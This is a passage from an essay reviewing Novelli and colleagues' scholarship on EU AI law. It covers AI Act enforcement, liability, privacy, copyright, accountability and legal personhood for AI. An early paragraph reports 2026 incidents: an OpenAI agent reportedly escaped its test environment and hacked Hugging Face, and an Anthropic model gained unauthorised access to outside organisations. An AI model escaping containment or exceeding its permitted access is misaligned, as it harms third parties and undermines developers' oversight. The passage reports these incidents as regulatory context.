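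Novelli and colleagues thought the classification of models could become a major source of conflict under the Act. They expected providers of models below 10^25 FLOPs to contest any decision to class those models as systemic risks, perhaps as far as the EU's Court of Justice, much as Amazon and Zalando had contested their status as very large platforms. Rich companies could use such cases to delay the stricter duties.

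The first public test of enforcement followed incidents in the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews, says that the AI Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman had already mentioned recalls in September as an option in extreme cases. By 6 December the Commission was assessing the replies and formal investigations could open that month, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

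Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises doubt about whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so a company could argue that its duties had not yet begun. The Commission could reply that some duties start earlier, since providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. The dispute is therefore about when the rules begin to apply, and computing power hardly matters to it. Enforcement is only four months old, so disputes over classification may still come.

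The forecast about staff has held up better. Novelli and colleagues wrote that hiring experts would be hard because the Office competes with some of the richest companies in the world. When enforcement began, the unit that evaluates models had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is a small team for the job, though the number alone does not prove that recruitment failed. The Office can also call on the Scientific Panel's 60 experts, but the Panel first met only shortly before enforcement started, almost two years after the Act entered into force.

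### Liability for generative AI

The AI Act sets obligations for companies but does not establish who pays when a model causes harm. In *Generative AI in EU law*, Novelli and colleagues examine this question and three other areas of law. Novelli worked on every part except the one on intellectual property, which Hacker and Giorgio Spedicato wrote.

They discuss two directives that the Commission proposed in 2022. The new Product Liability Directive makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. The AI Liability Directive was meant for cases where somebody was at fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and presume that any company that refused had breached its duty of care.

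General-purpose AI models have their own classification, so a victim might not benefit from rules written for high-risk systems. The evidence may not exist either, because the AI Act requires automatic logs only for high-risk systems. If an ordinary chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice, the victim may need a record of the conversation to win in court, but the Act does not oblige the model's provider to keep one.

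Novelli and colleagues would extend the duty to disclose evidence to all GPAI models, with exemptions for less risky ones. Companies would hand over an incident report, interaction logs and training data documentation. They would also have incentives to warn people whom their models may have harmed, though they have a reason not to, since a warning could lead to claims against them.

Their proposal for judging fault is less convincing. Because a general model has no single intended purpose, they would look at how well the developer controls the randomness of its output, for example by lowering the "temperature", which makes unlikely words rarer. But a predictable model can still be wrong, and one with no randomness might give every user the same dangerous advice.

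The law has since moved away from their plan. The Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive in 2025, so national law still governs fault-based claims. Member states must write the new Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it will cover software, including AI, that companies put on the market after that date. It compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for discrimination as such. A job applicant rejected by a biased model will therefore have to rely on other laws. The withdrawn directive might have made her case easier to prove.

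Calls for EU liability rules have resumed. In a 2025 study for the European Parliament, the legal scholar Andrea Bertolini recommended strict liability for high-risk AI. Such a rule would help the job applicant but would still not cover the chatbot user.

### Privacy, copyright and cybersecurity

Privacy law creates a problem for developers before a model goes on sale, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for training on personal data and they cannot ask everyone on the internet for consent. Developers can sometimes argue that their legitimate interests outweigh those of the people concerned, but the GDPR offers no such general balancing test for sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. The Court of Justice has held, in a case involving Meta, that data can count as sensitive if they allow someone to infer such facts. On that reading,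 the GDPR may prohibit training on much ordinary web text.

Prompts raise the same difficulty, since a user who asks a chatbot to write an email about a colleague's illness cannot consent on the colleague's behalf. Novelli and colleagues propose a new exemption for training on sensitive data, with strong safeguards, to allow socially useful AI in fields such as medicine. They also argue that a model can count as personal data if someone could extract facts about individuals from it. People might then demand that the developer delete the whole model. "Machine unlearning", which removes the influence of particular data without retraining from scratch, could be a milder remedy, but they accept that it is technically difficult and may leave traces.

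In copyright, the uncertainty concerns an EU exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of text. Companies may copy works for this purpose unless the owners object, but may keep the copies only as long as the mining requires. If mining means training alone, a developer that trained on a news article would have to delete it before testing the model. Hacker and Spedicato recommend a broad reading that includes testing, and they want developers to respect owners' objections, as the AI Act already requires. However, copyright exceptions must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and a model that produces substitutes for the articles it was trained on may create such a conflict.

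Hacker and Spedicato are less concerned about imitating an author's style, since most European legal systems do not protect it. A novel in the manner of Dr. Seuss does not by itself infringe copyright. A user who merely types a prompt probably gets no copyright in the result, because the law protects human creativity. Hacker and Spedicato suggest treating a model used by a business like an employee, so that the business would own the rights.

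The AI Act imposes cybersecurity duties on high-risk systems and on general-purpose models with systemic risk, but not on other general-purpose models. Yet thousands of products may depend on one of these smaller models, and an attacker who finds a hidden way into it could reach many of them at once. Novelli and colleagues propose making cybersecurity mandatory for all general-purpose AI and adding such AI to the list of important products in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. That list already includes operating systems, which play a similar role. The researchers argue that fixing a weakness once in the model is cheaper than fixing it in every product, but they do not estimate the cost for small developers.

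This proposal is in some tension with Novelli's wider case against the AI Act. Here he and his co-authors want one strict rule for a whole class of technology, regardless of setting, because the weakness lies in the model and the developer is best placed to fix it. The same reasoning supports many of the Act's duties for model providers.

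## Accountability and legal personhood for AI systems

Duties for developers and deployers achieve little unless someone can ask them what they did and judge the answer. In *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023) treat this questioning and judgment as the core of accountability. They criticise European policy documents for using the word loosely, sometimes for a principle and sometimes for practices such as audits, and the draft AI Act for leaving it undefined.

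### Accountability as answerability

They follow the public administration scholar Mark Bovens in defining an agent as accountable if it must justify its conduct to a forum that can supervise it, question it and pass judgment. The agent and the forum can each be a person or an organisation. The relation usually begins when someone delegates a task. For example, patients leave diagnosis to a hospital, and the hospital owes them an account of how it did the job.

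Accountability requires three things. First, the agent and the forum must recognise each other's authority, the agent's to act and the forum's to judge. Without this, the agent has no obligation to explain itself. Second, someone outside must be able to interrogate the agent, because people who answer only to their own conscience may be morally responsible but are not accountable. Third, the forum's supervision must limit the agent's power to do the job however it likes.

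These conditions separate accountability from transparency. A hospital that publishes its software's error rates but refuses to discuss a missed tumour is transparent without being accountable. Liability differs from both because it determines who pays or suffers a penalty. Under strict liability, a manufacturer can owe compensation however well it explains itself. A hospital may have to explain a harmless error to a regulator without owing anyone money.

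Novelli and colleagues describe any accountability relation by seven features. Their example is a bank that uses AI to assess a loan applicant, but the same features apply to a hospital. Suppose the hospital's software checks scans for tumours and misses one in a young woman because few scans in the training data came from patients her age.

| Feature | Question | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Context | What for? | Image analysis that supports a doctor's diagnosis |
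| Range | About what? | How the hospital chose, used and monitored the software |
| Agent | Who? | The hospital |
| Forum | To whom? | The patient, a health regulator or a court |
| Standard | According to what? | Accuracy, fairness between age groups, negligence law |
| Process | How? | A request for an explanation, an audit or a lawsuit |
| Implications | What follows? | A new diagnosis, compensation or suspension of the software |

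The answers depend on which agent is being held accountable. If the patient questions the supplier instead, the range becomes the design of the software and the choice of training data. Each party can also point to another. The doctor relied on the software, the hospital relied on the supplier, and the supplier assumed that a doctor would check every scan. This is the problem of "many hands", and it can leave nobody accountable. A problem of "many eyes" also arises when the patient, a medical regulator and a data protection authority all demand answers by different criteria and the procedures accumulate.

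Novelli and his co-authors would distribute accountability according to how people and technology each contributed to the outcome. They give no rule for measuring these contributions, so the seven questions work better as a checklist for finding gaps than as a way to divide accountability.

Accountability can serve four goals, and lawmakers rarely stress them equally. Compliance means binding the agent to standards, for instance by checking the accuracy of tumour-detection software before a hospital buys it. Report means keeping records that make an explanation possible, such as what the software flagged and what the doctor decided. Oversight means gathering and evaluating evidence, as when an auditor compares missed tumours across age groups. Enforcement means imposing consequences, such as compensation or an order to stop using the software.

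Novelli and colleagues recommend that lawmakers choose which goal of accountability to emphasise according to their aims: compliance to build agreement on values, oversight and report to earn public trust, and enforcement to share out the costs of AI. They thought the AI Act leaned towards preventing harm, and they expected EU rules on what happens after harm to become more prominent. The record so far is mixed, since the Commission can now fine model providers but has withdrawn the AI Liability Directive.

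Every agent they list is a human or an organisation. That leaves open what should happen when an AI system causes harm that nobody intended or could reasonably have prevented. One answer is to make the system a legal person.

### Personhood as a link, with the company as a test

Novelli, Bongiovanni and Sartor (2021), in *A conceptual framework for legal personality and its application to AI*, begin with how the word "person" links facts to bundles of rights and duties in legal reasoning. For example, a human being is a person in law, and a person in law can make contracts, own property and sue. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross thought that such terms mean nothing beyond the rules they connect.

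According to the legal philosopher Neil MacCormick, a legal institution has rules for its beginning, its effects and its end. A company, for example, begins when founders pool money for a common purpose and complete the formalities. It can then own property and must pay for damage it causes, and it may cease to exist when its purpose becomes unattainable. Knowing all these rules is enough to run a company, but not to explain why the law treats it as a person, or why it can own a house but not marry.

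Novelli and his co-authors place the missing reasons in a "meta-institutional" layer of purposes, values and shared beliefs behind the rules. They use the philosopher Hubert Schwyzer's thought experiment about a society that performs chess as a religious ritual. Every move follows the usual rules, but nobody wins or loses, because winning belongs to the wider practice of competitive games. In the same way, companies are legal persons because people want to hold property and take on debts together, separately from their private affairs. That purpose justifies economic rights but not a right to marry. Human beings have more rights because other reasons, such as dignity, apply to them.

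The account works well for companies because lawyers largely agree on what companies are for, but people dispute what AI is for. Novelli and colleagues name properties that might count in favour of personhood, including cognitive capacity, sentience and economic usefulness, and hold that none is enough alone. An advanced system might reason well and be economically useful without being sentient. Legislators would have to weigh these properties without guidance on how much each should count.

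The three propose a halfway stage, "legal subjectivity", which gives an entity some legal recognition without general personhood. Italian courts recognise an unborn child's interests in this way and have awarded damages for injuries to it. The law might recognise the contracts an AI agent makes while its owner holds the resulting rights and debts, and might cap the owner's liability. If owners could lose only the money they had committed to the agent, it would be much closer to full personhood. Novelli and his co-authors want legislators to make such a change, because AI systems differ too much from existing legal persons for judges to rely on analogy. In the EU, each member state decides who counts as a person.

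### How theory and technology have shaped the debate

In *AI as Legal Persons*, Novelli, Floridi and Sartor explain the history of the debate mainly through legal theory and technical progress. On what they call the singularist view, anything that can hold a single right or duty is a legal person, so an animal or a river with legal protection already qualifies. On the cluster view, a person needs a large bundle of rights, duties and powers, like those of an adult or a company. They argue that optimism about technology encourages scholars to discuss large bundles, and that disappointment leads them to return to single rights.

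In the 1980s, most legal scholars asked narrow questions, such as whether a computer could be an author. In 1992 the American legal theorist Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI could manage a trust or claim constitutional rights. He saw serious obstacles to both, including AI's inability to handle unforeseen events and moral dilemmas. But he thought a concrete legal job was a better test than whether machines can think. In the 2000s, as software agents began to learn and make deals online, more scholars favoured legal personhood.

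In 2017 the European Parliament suggested "electronic personhood" for the most advanced robots, mainly to settle who pays for the damage they cause. In an open letter, 156 experts opposed the idea, and the European Commission did not adopt it. Also in 2017, Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to a robot called Sophia, largely for publicity.

Since 2017, AI has become much more powerful and scholars have written more about legal personhood for AI systems, but they have also become more pessimistic about granting it broadly. Support for personhood therefore follows AI's capabilities less closely than the theory suggests. Novelli and his co-authors attribute this pessimism partly to criticism of concrete proposals, which means that political factors can matter more than technological ones.

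Later versions of the theory include more causes. Novelli, Floridi, the legal theorist Gunther Teubner and colleagues (2024) add the role AI systems actually play in social and digital institutions. In the *Journal of Law and Society*, Novelli, Floridi and Sartor use five factors and argue that the debate over AI legal personhood stays stable until several of them converge. A theory with five factors fits the debate's history more easily than one with two, but it is also harder to refute.

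Novelli and colleagues doubt that courts will grant AI systems personhood without legislation. They rely on the legal scholar Nadia Banteka's study of American cases about artificial entities. The condition that judges cited most often was a basis in statute (45%), followed by the ability to sue and be sued (15%). The second condition is circular, since an entity normally gains that ability by becoming a person. Judges also asked whether the entity was a group of individuals, which would usually include companies but not AI systems. Novelli and colleagues conclude that, without legislation, AI systems would have to fill social roles for a long time before gaining personhood, as companies did.

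Novelli and his co-authors expected EU lawmakers to leave legal personhood for AI alone for years, and so far lawmakers have. They thought the debate over the next 5 to 20 years would concern agents that act for their users, not machines with human-level intelligence. They suggested that low-risk assistants might receive some limited legal autonomy and that, in the more distant future, an AI linked to someone's brain might count as part of that person. Their technical forecast assumed that rapid improvements soon reach a plateau, which progress since 2024 has contradicted.

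### What Novelli's book changes

Hart Publishing published Novelli's book on legal personhood in February 2026, according to the bookseller Wildy. Wildy's summary of *The Concept of Legal Personhood* (2026) outlines a "radial conception", in which personhood has a core case, often the adult citizen of sound mind, and people extend it outwards through metaphors and similar mental tools. In his doctoral thesis, Novelli had explained personhood mainly through metaphysics, by asking which facts make a legal status exist. The book gives a larger role to how people think.

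The radial conception could explain why some extensions of legal personhood seem natural and others absurd. An AI agent that negotiates and closes deals is easy to compare to an employee or a company, while a program that sorts photographs is not. But a metaphor can persuade people without justifying the extension. Even if the radial conception correctly predicts that legislators will accept AI persons, the legislators still need the kind of reasons that the earlier framework put in its meta-institutional layer.

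### Limited personhood and the shield objection

The best case for a limited status concerns harm that nobody could have prevented. Suppose a firm buys an AI agent that meets every standard, uses it to trade goods online, and supervises it carefully, but the agent misreads unusual data and costs other traders €1 million. If liability depends on fault, the traders recover nothing. If the firm is strictly liable, it may go bankrupt over a mistake it could not foresee, and other firms may stop using such agents. An agent with legal personality could hold its own assets, and the traders could recover their losses from those. Novelli and colleagues add that setting up a separate company for every agent, which would have a similar effect, could be costly and inefficient.

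This argument is instrumental, resting on benefits to people rather than on what AI deserves. Novelli had considered personhood as a way to fit AI into society in his own paper, *Legal personhood for the integration of AI systems in the social context* (2023). Alexander, Simon and Pinard's *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) compares fictional personhood with legal identity as options for future systems.

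The main objection comes from the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, who argued in 2017 that manufacturers and users could use an AI system's legal personhood to avoid liability. If the trading agent owned only €100,000, the traders would recover at most a tenth of their loss, while the firm kept whatever the agent had earned for it in better months. The firm would also have less reason to choose a safer agent. Bryson still opposes legal personhood for AI systems in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy* (2026).

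Companies also shield their owners from liability, but courts can sometimes set that protection aside, and society accepts the protection because it encourages people to invest together. Novelli and colleagues find it harder to identify such a common enterprise behind an AI system. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *People and Persons* (2026) draws a related contrast between companies, which consist partly of living people, and AI, which processes what people have said and made in the past. Floridi has also been sceptical. In 2018 he and Taddeo wrote in *Nature* that the Romans would have denied robots legal personhood.

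Legislators could weaken the objection by requiring a minimum fund and insurance, and by removing the liability cap in cases of fraud. But insurance protects the traders whether or not the agent is a legal person. An expert group appointed by the Commission recommended strict liability for high-risk AI, suggested compulsory insurance and rejected personhood. The Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (2026) also favors treating AI as a tool under product liability law. Supporters of personhood therefore need to identify a problem that insurance cannot solve. Contracts are the most likely to pose one, but the law can treat an agent's deals as those of the firm that runs it.

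A fund also wouldn't make anyone answer questions, so people would still have to be accountable even if an AI person with money could be liable. The traders would want to know why the firm trusted the agent and how its developer had tested it, and only those two companies could tell them.

The European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI) points out that the law in some cases already allows legal personhood for software with very little human oversight. A firm might therefore also shield itself from liability by putting its AI agent inside a thinly funded company, even where AI itself cannot be a legal person.

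### Laws and rulings in 2025 and 2026

American state legislators have mostly moved to rule out AI personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine legislatures that have introduced or enacted laws denying AI personhood, consciousness or moral status. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed such laws between 2022 and 2024. Tennessee's governor signed another in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026).

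Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill in March 2026 by 94 votes to 2. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, thinks AI should have no more rights than a hammer, and SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that he also worries about people trying to marry AI companions. A Kentucky proposal would address the shield objection by preventing anyone from using AI to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

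Novelli and his co-authors treated the lack of supportive statutes as a barrier to recognition by the courts. In these states the barrier is now higher, because judges would have to overcome a statute that forbids recognition.

Courts have shown little interest in going further. In March 2025 a US federal appeals court ruled in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright, so Stephen Thaler could not register an image with his AI system as its author. The court based its decision on the wording of the Copyright Act and did not need a general theory of AI's legal status. Quartz (2026) links the question of AI rights to a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, but Anthropic is claiming free speech for itself, so a court could rule in its favour without giving the model any rights.

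The Regulatory Review criticises the state laws as premature because they permanently close the question of AI personhood while research on AI cognition continues. But legislatures can repeal these laws, so they are not permanent. The criticism is more convincing when legislators also try to settle whether AI systems are sentient, because a state can decide who has legal rights but cannot settle a question of fact by vote. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, still a bill, would declare AI systems nonsentient as well as bar them from personhood.
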